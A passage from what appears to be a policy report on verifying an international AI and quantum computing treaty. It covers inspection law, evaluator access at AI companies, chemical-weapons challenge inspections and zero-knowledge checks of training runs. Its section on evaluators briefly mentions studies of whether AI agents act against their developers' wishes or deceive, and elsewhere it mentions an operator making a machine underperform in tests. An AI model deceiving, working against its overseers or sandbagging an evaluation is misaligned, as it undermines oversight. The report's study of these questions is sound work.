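A treaty cannot override the US Constitution, whose Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled that safety inspectors needed a warrant to enter a plumbing and electrical business in Idaho after its owner turned them away. The court makes exceptions for closely regulated trades. In 2015 it counted only four (selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard), and data centres and quantum laboratories were not among them.

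Congress dealt with this problem for chemical inspections in a 1998 law that could serve as a model. The government first asks for the owner's consent, which the owner may withhold for any reason or none. If the owner does so for a routine inspection, officials can get an administrative warrant by showing a judge that they chose the site under the treaty's normal procedures. For an inspection that another country has demanded because it suspects cheating, officials need a criminal search warrant, which requires probable cause.

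Routine visits to declared data centres could work under these rules, but inspecting suspicious sites would be much harder. The best evidence against such a site might come from a foreign spy or an intercepted message that the accusing government would not want to show an American judge. The request for consent also warns the owner, and the operator can replace a forbidden workload with a permitted one long before a judge signs the warrant.

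The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property that it takes. In a 1984 case about safety data that the chemical company Monsanto had given to pesticide regulators, the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can count as property. It also held that disclosing data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, could be a taking that required compensation. Monsanto had no such claim for data submitted after 1978, because by then the law had warned companies that officials might use or disclose it.

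Congress might therefore try to limit the cost of an AI treaty by making inspection a condition of something companies want, such as a licence for a large data centre. But courts might reject that condition. In a 2015 case about raisin growers, the Supreme Court held that selling ordinary produce was not a special government benefit for which people could be made to give up their property. An AI company could argue that running its own computers is not a special government benefit either.

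Compensation matters because even a small risk adds up over repeated visits. Suppose each visit has a 1 per cent chance of causing a serious leak (an invented figure) and a company receives ten visits a year. If the visits are independent, the chance of at least one leak in five years is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40 per cent. For a secret worth $1 billion, the expected loss would be about $400 million.

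The Chemical Weapons Convention says the OPCW is not liable for leaks by its staff, so the 1998 law lets companies sue the US government instead. The law also sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for knowingly leaking confidential business information, and its confidentiality rules apply to international inspectors. But inspectors normally have immunity, and an American court could try one only if the head of the OPCW waived it. As a further protection, the Senate approved the convention on the condition that no sample collected in the United States may leave the country for analysis. A similar rule for AI would keep all recorded network traffic in the United States, and foreign inspectors would have to trust the equipment that analysed it there.

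### Confidentiality duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models and request access to them, including their source code. Officials and outside experts must protect trade secrets, request only the data they strictly need, keep the data secure, and delete them when they are no longer needed. For AI systems in high-risk uses such as hiring, national authorities can see source code only after tests and documents have proved insufficient.

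A treaty agency could follow this order, asking for documents first and for code only if the documents leave a question open. The act also lets European regulators share confidential information with authorities elsewhere, but only under an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Negotiators would need to write such an agreement before inspectors could use European files to check a declaration.

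### What AI companies allow now

AI companies have recently begun voluntarily letting outsiders into their offices. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a Californian non-profit that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six staff received company equipment and workspace. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions.

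*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes METR's first major report from inside Anthropic, on how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Over eleven weeks, an unpaid METR team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing, staffing and test scores. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

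Readers can't check how METR reached that conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying the information could accelerate other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes a second opinion especially useful.

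So much was probably removed because METR asked about the speed of research, and evidence about that can show competitors how to catch up. Earlier in 2026, METR had assessed whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. Evidence of such behaviour may embarrass a company, and any of the four could withdraw partway or redact non-public information. Yet METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* found that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

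On 4 December, White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give a House of Commons committee the full, unredacted report. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day that a reason to withhold material from the public did not justify withholding it from a committee that would keep it confidential, and asked for a copy by 11 December. Byrne's argument is persuasive in principle, and the OPCW's three levels of secrecy rest on the same idea, but a company would still want to know how the committee planned to store the document.

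Despite the redactions, access gave METR information that outsiders lacked. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic publicly said in August that AI was speeding up its research less than twofold. In a confidential version that METR read, the company called it plausible that the true figure was higher than 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

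OpenAI offers narrower access. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which it published on 16 November, named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The arrangements include an agreed scope, a secure workspace on site, cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest, and rules on when the assessors may publish.

| Assessor and company | Staff and duration | Subject |
|---|---|---|
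| METR at Anthropic | About 2.5 full-time equivalents for 11 weeks | How far AI speeds up AI research |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 people for 4 months | Whether models try to undermine human control |
| Transluce at OpenAI | An on-site team for 6 weeks | Whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) described Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as an essential part of the deal. By 4 December, Apollo had used that right to say that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI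 Safety Pilot* (2026). The article also reported researchers' warnings that the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a firm finding.

A company that volunteers access can choose who gets it. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute in September, a month before it announced METR's new access. Treaty inspections could not work that way, because a company or state with something to hide would choose a different inspector or a narrower question.

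### Why a rival state's inspectors are a harder case

METR has strong reasons to protect the secrets it learns. It doesn't sell AI models, it is subject to American courts, and after a serious leak other companies would probably stop letting it in. METR (2026) describes elaborate precautions, including six levels of confidentiality, background checks, and training in which new staff practise answering awkward questions. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. METR also warns them not to bet on public prediction markets about subjects they may have inside knowledge of.

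Even careful evaluators are targets for thieves. METR (2026) reports that in March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them use public AI models at METR's expense, and that in May others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information, but called both incidents near-misses. A treaty agency holding secrets from every major AI company would attract the world's best-equipped intelligence services.

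Redaction would not protect companies' secrets from a rival state's inspectors. Anthropic let METR see the evidence and then kept it out of the published report. If Chinese officials had done the review instead, they would have learned the secrets as soon as they read the evidence. If Anthropic had withheld it from them, they would have had only the company's word. American readers may trust METR's judgement about evidence they can't see, but China would hardly accept METR's judgement as proof that the United States was keeping a treaty.

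To enforce a cap on computation, treaty inspectors would mostly need chip counts, cable plans and records of use. They would not usually need to measure how fast a company's research is improving, as METR set out to do, which requires an understanding of the company's training methods. Anthropic also names computing information as commercially sensitive, so companies would still object, but they would disclose less than METR's unredacted report contains.

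Companies would also want a say in who the inspectors are. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can reject named inspectors in advance. Under an AI treaty, the United States could use such a rule to turn away anyone with links to Chinese AI companies, and China could do the same to Americans. The agency would then have to recruit from other countries, but many of the people who understand the largest AI clusters work for the companies that built them. A cooling-off period would reduce the conflict of interest, though after two years away from the industry an expert may not recognise the newest equipment.

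## Negotiating access and judging refusals

Managed access is an arms-control procedure for admitting inspectors to places that hold unrelated secrets. The host may hide those secrets but must answer the inspectors' question some other way. The most detailed version is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members can demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, declared or not.

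### How a challenge inspection works

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives states the right to demand a visit. The accusing state sends the OPCW its request, along with the information behind its suspicion. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the visit only if three quarters of its 41 members, or 31, vote against it within 12 hours because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

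*Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the part of the convention's verification annex on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the timetable. The table gives the latest permitted times for a site the host has not declared.

| Hours before or after the inspectors reach the country | What must happen by then |
|---|---|
| 12 before | The OPCW tells the host which site the inspectors will visit |
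| 12 after | The host starts recording vehicles that leave the site |
| 24 after | The host accepts the perimeter the accuser has drawn, or proposes another |
| 36 after | The host takes the inspectors to the perimeter |
| 108 after | The host lets the inspectors in |
| 192 after | The inspectors finish, unless the host agrees to a longer visit |

The accuser draws the perimeter at least 10 metres outside any building. The host may propose a different perimeter, but it must enclose the whole of the accuser's. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, the host's perimeter becomes final, though the host must still give access inside the accuser's. The host can therefore gain time by arguing over the perimeter, but can't put a building off limits that way. Meanwhile, the inspectors can film departing traffic and take air and soil samples along the perimeter.

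A host can take up to five days to open a site after learning that inspectors want to see it. At declared plants that handle the listed chemicals, the maximum is about 39 hours. A five-day delay may not matter much at a chemical plant, where traces can survive a hasty clean-up, but a data centre can switch workloads in minutes. An AI treaty would need much shorter deadlines or records made before the host knew about the inspection.

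Once the inspectors are inside, the host may remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to checking for listed chemicals. It may also limit how many buildings or rooms the inspectors enter, but they choose which ones. If they can enter 12 of 40 rooms, they have a 30 per cent chance of picking the only room containing evidence of a violation. If the host has spread the evidence over two rooms, the chance of picking at least one is 52 per cent.

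In return, the host must make "every reasonable effort" to show that anything it has covered or closed is unrelated to the suspicion. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The inspectors' report must assess how much access they received, so other governments will learn if a host covered everything without explanation. Managed access also applies to routine visits to ordinary chemical plants, under the rules in Acts Online's *Activities Not Prohibited under this Convention in accordance with Article VI*.

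### Why no state has requested one

By August 2025 the OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections and 3,518 inspections related to chemical weapons, but no challenge inspections, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). The voting rule does not explain the lack of challenge inspections, because an accused state would need 31 votes to stop one.

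The political consequences for the accuser are a better explanation. It has to make a formal allegation and may have to reveal what its spies know. If the inspectors arrive five days later and find nothing, the accuser loses credibility and a guilty host can say that the inspectors cleared it. Trapp (2019) notes in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* that the convention leaves members to weigh the consequences of a formal procedure against those of informal measures. Trapp, a chemist who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, adds that the organisation treated many administrative failures as "implementation deficiencies" to avoid the hostility that an accusation of non-compliance would cause.

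Members also have gentler options, such as asking another state for a written explanation, which it must give within 10 days. If Anyone Builds It's *Article XI Dispute Resolution*, part of a draft AI treaty, is based on this procedure but allows only five days because digital developments spread quickly. Members have also asked the OPCW for special missions, and OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) lists such missions in Syria, Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom over the previous decade. Most of these governments wanted the OPCW's help, so nobody had to force them to open a site.

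States also tend not to use formal challenges against a violator with a great-power patron, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), who compared 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*. Russia, Syria's patron, could not have blocked an inspection alone, but it could veto any punishment in the UN Security Council. Two years after the 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people, Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, still called requesting a challenge inspection "uncharted territory". The Arms Control Association (2021) urged members to set a precedent.

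The practical arrangements are also incomplete. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 members had not told the OPCW where inspectors should enter their country, and 20 had given no usable information about visas. A government can exploit such gaps to delay inspectors without openly refusing them.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would let unusual readings from AI monitoring equipment trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make the accusation. This would avoid much of the political harm that an accusation can cause. However, Kimpson's power monitor, described earlier, raised a false alarm after less than nine hours, so negotiators would have to set the threshold high enough to keep inspectors from investigating faulty readings.

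### A hypothetical visit to a mixed site

Suppose a treaty limits quantum computers to 10,000 physical qubits and training runs to 10²⁶ operations. A rival state demands to inspect a site with three halls. Hall A contains a neutral-atom quantum computer that the host has declared as having 3,000 qubits. Hall B contains 20,000 H100 chips belonging to a cloud company, and Hall C contains 1,000 more that an intelligence agency uses for secret work. The rival alleges that the quantum computer is over the limit and that the company has linked the two sets of chips for a forbidden training run.

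Trapp explains that inspectors have to turn the political question of whether a state is complying into technical questions they can answer with accepted methods. The table shows how they might do this.

| | Hall A: quantum computer | Hall B: company's chips | Hall C: secret tenant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the host covers** | Control screens and calibration settings | Screens and customers' names | The whole interior |
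| **What the inspectors check** | Laser power, optics and camera images of the atoms | A random sample of 300 chips, and every cable leaving the hall | Power supply, cooling pipes and cables at the outer wall |
| **What they can answer** | Whether the hardware could hold more than 10,000 atoms | Whether the chips match the declaration and connect to Hall C | Whether the hall could run enough chips to matter |
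| **What remains unknown** | The machine's error rates | What the chips computed before the visit, unless monitors were already recording | What the agency computes |

The inspectors never enter Hall C. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 1,000 chips need about 1.3 megawatts. At the training speed assumed earlier, those chips would take about eight years to reach 10²⁶ operations. If the agency had secretly installed newer Blackwell chips, the same power would run about 700 of them, and they would still need more than five years. The agency could switch off extra chips during the visit, so the inspectors should check the maximum capacity of the power supply and cooling system as well as the meter reading.

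This reasoning works only if no data cable connects Hall C to Hall B. If the host refuses to let inspectors trace the cables, the inspectors can no longer treat the agency's chips separately, and their conclusions about both halls become much weaker. The host should therefore leave the secret hall's connections visible when it hides the contents.

For Hall B, the inspectors would start from an equipment list. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes a confidential inventory of chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling, modelled on the itemised lists of nuclear material that the IAEA requires. She rates this as hard to carry out for now because no international body has the power to demand such an inventory.

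Two rules in the Chemical Weapons Convention would cause problems in an AI data centre. The convention lets a host log off its computers, which could remove evidence of what the chips were doing, so an AI treaty should require operators to preserve logs from the moment they receive notice of an inspection. The convention also exempts people and their private cars from checks as they leave. That is reasonable when the evidence is tonnes of chemicals, but an employee could carry out the weights of a forbidden model on a drive.

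In Hall A, the inspectors can't run the quantum computer themselves. Under the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *General Rules of Verification*, inspectors may not operate any facility and must ask its staff to do so. A similar rule would matter little if the treaty limited physical qubits, because the inspectors could judge the machine's capacity from its lasers and optics. If the treaty limited logical qubits, they would depend on tests run by an operator who might want the machine to perform badly.

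### Who would inspect

Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that states inspected each other directly in 95 per cent of the inspection arrangements in bilateral treaties. Multilateral treaties used an international institution's inspectors in 47 per cent of cases, about ten times the bilateral rate. The researchers recommend a new international inspectorate for AI, because hundreds of mutual inspections would be difficult to coordinate and a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. But their recommendation assumes a treaty with many members. If the United States and China made an agreement alone, they could inspect each other directly, as states did under most earlier bilateral treaties.

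Existing inspectorates are small. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, and the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities. Permanent monitoring takes many more people per site. Under the INF Treaty, the United States kept 30 resident inspectors beside a single Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years.

The number of inspectors an AI treaty needs depends heavily on how small a violation they must detect. Suppose, using invented figures, that inspectors visit 200 large data centres twice a year, that each inspector spends 100 days a year on site, and that checking a chip takes 20 minutes. Sampling 300 chips per visit would require about 50 inspectors. Sampling 2,995, which would expose a violation one-tenth the size, would require about 500. Baker roughly estimated the direct costs of inspecting AI data centres and found them similar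 to or lower than those that states already accept for nuclear inspections.

Most of these inspectors could be technicians, since reading serial numbers requires no knowledge of machine learning. The treaty would also need a smaller group who could tell whether a declared job should have needed fewer chips, or whether a laser system could trap more atoms. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 50 specialists $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, about half a per cent of the price of the Colossus 1 data centre. Governments could afford this but might not fund it. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) reports, for example, that the United States has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

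Quantum specialists may be even harder to find than AI specialists, because a treaty agency would compete with DARPA's benchmarking programme for the same small group of experts.

Specialist inspectors would often have worked for the companies they inspect, or hope to work for them later. The OPCW limits most inspectors to seven years, which prevents them from holding permanent posts but means they must then find other work. It has found it difficult to keep the right mix of skills under this limit. In November 2024 its members allowed it to rehire former inspectors, which it says has had a "noticeable positive impact". An AI agency with a seven-year limit would lose people to the companies whose equipment they had just examined. It would do better to offer long careers and pay departing staff during a cooling-off period.

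The Chemical Weapons Convention's rules would shrink the pool of inspectors further. No citizen of the accusing or accused state may join a challenge inspection, so if the United States accused China, the team could include no American or Chinese citizens. Each member state may also reject individual inspectors. It has 30 days to object after the OPCW proposes a name, and it can still object after that, though a later objection takes effect only 30 days after it is made. Once notified of an inspection, a state can't remove anyone from the team, which prevents a host from using its right to object to delay an inspection already under way.

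In practice a government can withhold a visa instead. Levant News' *US accuses Syria of flouting Chemical Weapons Convention at UN* (2022) reported that Syria had refused to admit one OPCW expert, whom its ambassador accused of a "lack of objectivity and professionalism". An agency with several experts in each speciality can replace one who is rejected. But if only one of its experts understands neutral-atom computers, a host could prevent a proper inspection by rejecting that person.

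### What a refusal shows

A refusal is evidence of cheating only if cheats refuse more often than honest states do. Suppose 5 per cent of states are cheating, and cheats refuse inspections 80 per cent of the time. The table applies these rates to 1,000 states, 50 of them cheats and 950 honest. All figures are illustrative.

| | Honest states refuse 20% of the time | Honest states refuse 2% of the time |
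|---|---|---|
| Cheats that refuse | 40 | 40 |
| Honest states that refuse | 190 | 19 |
| Chance that a state that refuses is cheating | 40 ÷ 230 = 17% | 40 ÷ 59 = 68% |
| Chance that a state that accepts is cheating | 10 ÷ 770 = 1.3% | 10 ÷ 941 = 1.1% |

Honest states often refuse inspections that would expose their secrets. Managed access can make these refusals less common by letting states cover those secrets. A refusal then becomes much stronger evidence of cheating, because honest states rarely have other reasons to refuse.

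A challenge inspection would normally follow some other sign of cheating, so the starting probability of cheating would be higher than 5 per cent. If it were 30 per cent, a refusal would raise it to 63 per cent in the first case and 94 per cent in the second.

But managed access also helps cheats, who may accept a visit because they think they can cover the evidence. If cheats refused only 40 per cent of the time, and honest states 2 per cent, there would be a 51 per cent chance that a state that refused was cheating. For a state that accepted, the chance would rise to 3.1 per cent, before the inspectors had looked at anything. Negotiators therefore have to limit what hosts may cover, even if honest states would like to cover more.

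Syria cheated even though it accepted inspectors. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up more than 1,300 tons of chemical agents, but the OPCW could never confirm that its declaration was complete. Inspectors learned more after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. According to OPCW (2026), some of that government's former weapons experts provided information in August 2025 about a location with undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that by September 2026 the OPCW had confirmed that the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs.

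A refusal can also break a treaty without being a sign of anything worse. Wasil and colleagues write that the US State Department reported in January 2023 that Russia was violating New START, because it was keeping inspectors out and had not met the United States in the treaty's commission since October 2021. Because of the war in Ukraine, Russia would probably have refused whether or not it was within the treaty's weapons limits.

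When a host refuses access, governments can learn more from what it offers instead than from the refusal itself. A state that closes a room but lets inspectors measure the room's power supply is behaving as an honest state with a secret might. If it also rejects checks that would reveal almost nothing beyond whether it is complying, protecting a secret becomes a less convincing explanation for the refusal.

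### North Korea in 1993

North Korea refused an inspection after measurements had already contradicted its declaration. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium once, in 1990. The agency's analysis of samples from Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex, suggested that it had separated plutonium at least three times, and so might have more than it admitted. American satellite images showed what looked like two hidden stores of nuclear waste there. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect them, because the waste could show how much plutonium North Korea had produced. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear programme, and in March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

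Suppose the measurements alone had implied a 50 per cent chance that North Korea's declaration was false. Even if honest states refused access 20 per cent of the time to protect military bases, North Korea's refusal would have raised that chance to 80 per cent. The IAEA's governing board was right to refer the matter to the Security Council.

In 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting inspectors set aside the rods they needed to reconstruct the reactor's history. This was harder to explain as military secrecy, because an honest government protecting a military base would have wanted to preserve those rods, which could have cleared it without anyone entering the base. North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The IAEA never inspected the two suspected waste stores, so nobody outside the country knows exactly how much plutonium it was concealing in 1993.

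### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the 1990s was much weaker evidence of a violation than North Korea's refusal, because the United States used the inspections to spy on the country, which gave Iraq a reason to obstruct them whether or not it had banned weapons.

Under threat of invasion, Iraq readmitted UN inspectors in November 2002, and by March 2003 they had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. Their leader, Hans Blix, told the Security Council in February that Iraq had almost always given access promptly. But Iraq at first resisted private interviews with its scientists and flights by American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft. It also could not prove that it had destroyed all its old chemical and biological weapons, because it had destroyed many of them secretly in 1991 and kept poor records.

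The same method shows how much the inspections should have changed a suspicious government's mind. Suppose the government began 90 per cent sure that Iraq had weapons, and thought that under threat of war a guilty Iraq would open its sites half the time and an innocent Iraq 90 per cent of the time. Seeing the sites opened should have lowered its estimate only to 83 per cent. If the searches had an 80 per cent chance of finding any weapons that existed, finding none should have lowered it to 50 per cent. Finding none in a second, equally thorough and independent round would have lowered it to 17 per cent. These figures are also illustrative, but they show why more time would have been valuable. Blix said on 7 March that the remaining tasks would take months.

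The United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. In 2004 an American-led search team concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons when it was invaded, and had destroyed the chemical weapons it had not declared to the UN in 1991. Iraq could not give inspectors another way to confirm this because it had destroyed the weapons without witnesses. A laboratory that dismantles an oversized quantum computer before its government joins a treaty should therefore keep the parts and the records until inspectors have seen them.

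## Checks that give an answer without revealing the secret

A state that dismantled nuclear warheads under a treaty could avoid Iraq's mistake by inviting inspectors to watch, but it would not want them to learn how the warheads worked. The inspectors would need to make sure the host was not dismantling a mock-up and keeping the real warhead elsewhere. Physicists have worked on this problem since the 1990s, and some of their methods also apply to AI and quantum computing.

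### Information barriers

Inspectors under American and Russian treaties have counted missiles, submarines and bombers, which they could do without measuring the warheads. To check the warheads themselves, inspectors could use an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and releases only an agreed result, such as a green light for a pass or a red light for a fail.

In the Trilateral Initiative, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked from 1996 to 2002 on a way to monitor plutonium from nuclear weapons. Shea, in *The Trilateral Initiative*, recounts that they first looked for an instrument that could not pick up classified information at all. They found none, so they agreed to put sensitive instruments behind a barrier that would answer three questions:

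- Does the container hold plutonium?
- Does it hold at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as American and Russian weapons do?
- Is the mass of plutonium above an agreed minimum?

The instrument would not test whether the object was a warhead. By late 2001 the two countries had nearly settled a model agreement, but the Bush and Putin governments were less interested than their predecessors. They closed the initiative in 2002 and never negotiated the agreements needed to use it.

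A host could also cheat on a test of this kind. Glaser, Barak and Goldston pointed out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (2012) that once the parties set their thresholds, the host knows exactly which deceptions will pass. If the minimum were 2 kilograms of plutonium and a component contained 4 (invented figures), the host could remove almost half of it and still get a green light.

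Inspectors could instead compare each warhead with a reference warhead that they accept as real, perhaps because they chose it from a deployed missile. This would expose smaller changes, but it would need much more detailed data, and the barrier would have to protect all of it. Glaser and his co-authors therefore looked for a way to compare two warheads without recording the secret data.

### Comparing warheads with neutrons

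Glaser and colleagues borrowed the idea of a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. They illustrate it with marbles. Alice has two bags that contain the same number of marbles, and she wants to prove this to Bob without telling him the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same random number of marbles into both buckets of each pair. Bob chooses nine pairs and checks that they match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the marbles in both buckets.

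If each bag holds 30 marbles and each bucket already held 412, Bob counts 442 in each bucket. He learns that the bags match, but not whether they held 30 marbles or 300. If the bags were unequal, Alice could prepare one unequal pair of buckets to make up the difference, but Bob would leave that pair until last only one time in ten.

In 2014 the three researchers published a version for warheads in the journal Nature. A technical report of the same work, *A Zero Knowledge Protocol For Nuclear Warhead Verification*, explains that because the equipment never measures sensitive information, nobody has to hide it afterwards. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, set out the procedure and tested its main parts in a laboratory:

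1. Both sides agree on a target count for every detector, for example 1,200.
2. In private, the host shines neutrons through a genuine warhead and records the count at each detector position. The host then preloads fresh detectors with the difference between that count and the target.
3. The inspector decides at random which set of preloaded detectors to use with the reference warhead and which to use with each item under inspection.
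4. A neutron beam passes through each item onto its detectors, while both sides monitor the strength of the beam.
5. Both sides read the total in each detector.

Suppose a genuine warhead produces a count of 700 at one detector and 450 at another. The host preloads the detectors with 500 and 750, so both finish at about 1,200. The totals vary randomly by about 35, the square root of 1,200, as they would if the beam had passed through empty air. The inspector could have predicted this result, so it reveals only that the item matches the reference.

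A host with a fake warhead could preload a set of detectors to match the fake, but the inspector might use that set on the reference warhead instead. With one reference and one fake, this happens half the time. Glaser (2015) put the inspector's confidence at 50 per cent after one round and 95 per cent after five.

With more items, the host's best strategy is to fake all of them except the reference. If there are ten items, the host prepares nine sets of detectors for the fakes and one for the reference. There is a 1 in 10 chance that the inspector uses the set made for the reference on the reference, in which case the host escapes. Otherwise at least one item has the wrong detectors, and Philippe and colleagues assume that the test misses this 10 per cent of the time. The host's total chance of escaping is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19 per cent. A second, independent round would cut it to under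 4 per cent.

For the laboratory test, the researchers replaced the warhead with a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes. Their seven detectors were glass tubes of gel containing tiny droplets of superheated liquid. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, so each tube stores its count without electronics that either side could tamper with. The researchers measured a copy of the reference pattern and four fakes ten times each, then scored each object by how far its seven totals were from the target. A genuine object should score about 7 on average.

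| Object | Score | Chance that a genuine object would score at least this high |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Pattern reversed left to right | 453 | Less than 1 in 10¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added or removed (two fakes) | 133 and 88 | 3 in 10¹⁶ or less |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The last fake was a borderline case. Inspectors who rejected every object with a chance below 5 per cent would have caught it, but they would also have rejected one genuine object in 20. With a cut-off of 1 per cent, they would have accepted the fake. Longer exposures or repeated tests would separate fakes from genuine objects better. The researchers used only one angle and one neutron energy, and no nuclear material, so they did not find out how small a change in a real warhead the method could detect.

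### How a failed test can leak

A failed test may reveal a great deal about the warhead, even though a successful one reveals nothing. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues from the Sandia national laboratories in the United States, considers what would happen if the neutron beam never came on. The detectors would show only their preloaded counts, which form a negative image of the warhead. A slightly misaligned warhead would leave a faint outline. Errors too small to notice in one test could also add up over many.

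Inspectors would normally want to see the equipment reject a fake before trusting it, but that demonstration would also expose part of the negative. Marleau and colleagues suggest tipping the detectors into a box before anyone counts them, so that nobody knows which position each came from. They also point out that matching objects could all be empty containers. Inspectors therefore need a reference warhead they already trust, and they must keep track of it between inspections.

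A related method, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reduces each measurement to a single number. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (Fichtlscherer, Kemp and Brandt, 2026) shows how to reconstruct an object from many such numbers taken from different positions. The paper models simple symmetrical objects and leaves out the foil that would disguise the results in a real inspection, so it does not break the method. But it gives hosts a reason to limit the number of measurements, while inspectors want more of them to be surer of the result.

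### Re-running part of an AI computation

An AI company could face a similar test. Inspectors want to know whether its chips did the work it declared, and the company wants to keep its weights, data and code secret. Baker and colleagues propose using physically secured chips to repeat part of the declared work. For a training run, the procedure could go as follows:

1. The operator saves the weights at regular intervals, along with the code, the training data and the order in which the chips used the data.
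2. As the run proceeds, the operator gives the inspectors a hash of each saved file, as with network taps, so that nobody can alter the file unnoticed later.
3. After the run, the inspectors choose some of the intervals at random.
4. The operator loads the files for those intervals into a closed cluster, a small group of chips that both sides have examined and neither can enter alone. The cluster checks the files against the hashes and repeats the training from one saved set of weights to the next.
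5. The cluster compares its result with the operator's and reports only a match or a mismatch. Both sides then check that its memory is blank.

Suppose a run of 10²⁶ operations has 100,000 intervals, and the operator has faked 1 per cent of them. Re-running 300 intervals gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a fake, by the same rule as for sampling chips. This takes 3 × 10²³ operations, or 0.3 per cent of the original work, which 290 H100s could do in 30 days. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, the chips would cost about $9 million.

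The inspectors could not save much by using a smaller cluster and waiting longer. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with a trillion weights would fill the built-in memory of 200 H100s. A smaller cluster would have to keep moving data to and from slower storage.

If the cluster has no other output, 300 results can leak at most 300 bits, even if somebody has tampered with it, whereas a terabyte of model weights contains 8 trillion bits. The same leak would matter far more in a warhead inspection, because seven bits are enough to give the mass of a component to the nearest 1 per cent of an agreed range. Some of an AI company's secrets are just as short, such as the proportions of its training data mix, so the company would still want to control which questions the cluster could answer.

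A match shows that the files record a real computation, but the inspectors also need to know what it was for. Code labelled as a weather forecast could also train a language model. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still have to develop tests for code and data designed to fool a partial re-run. The inspectors would also need power readings or records from network taps to show that the chips had no time for other work.

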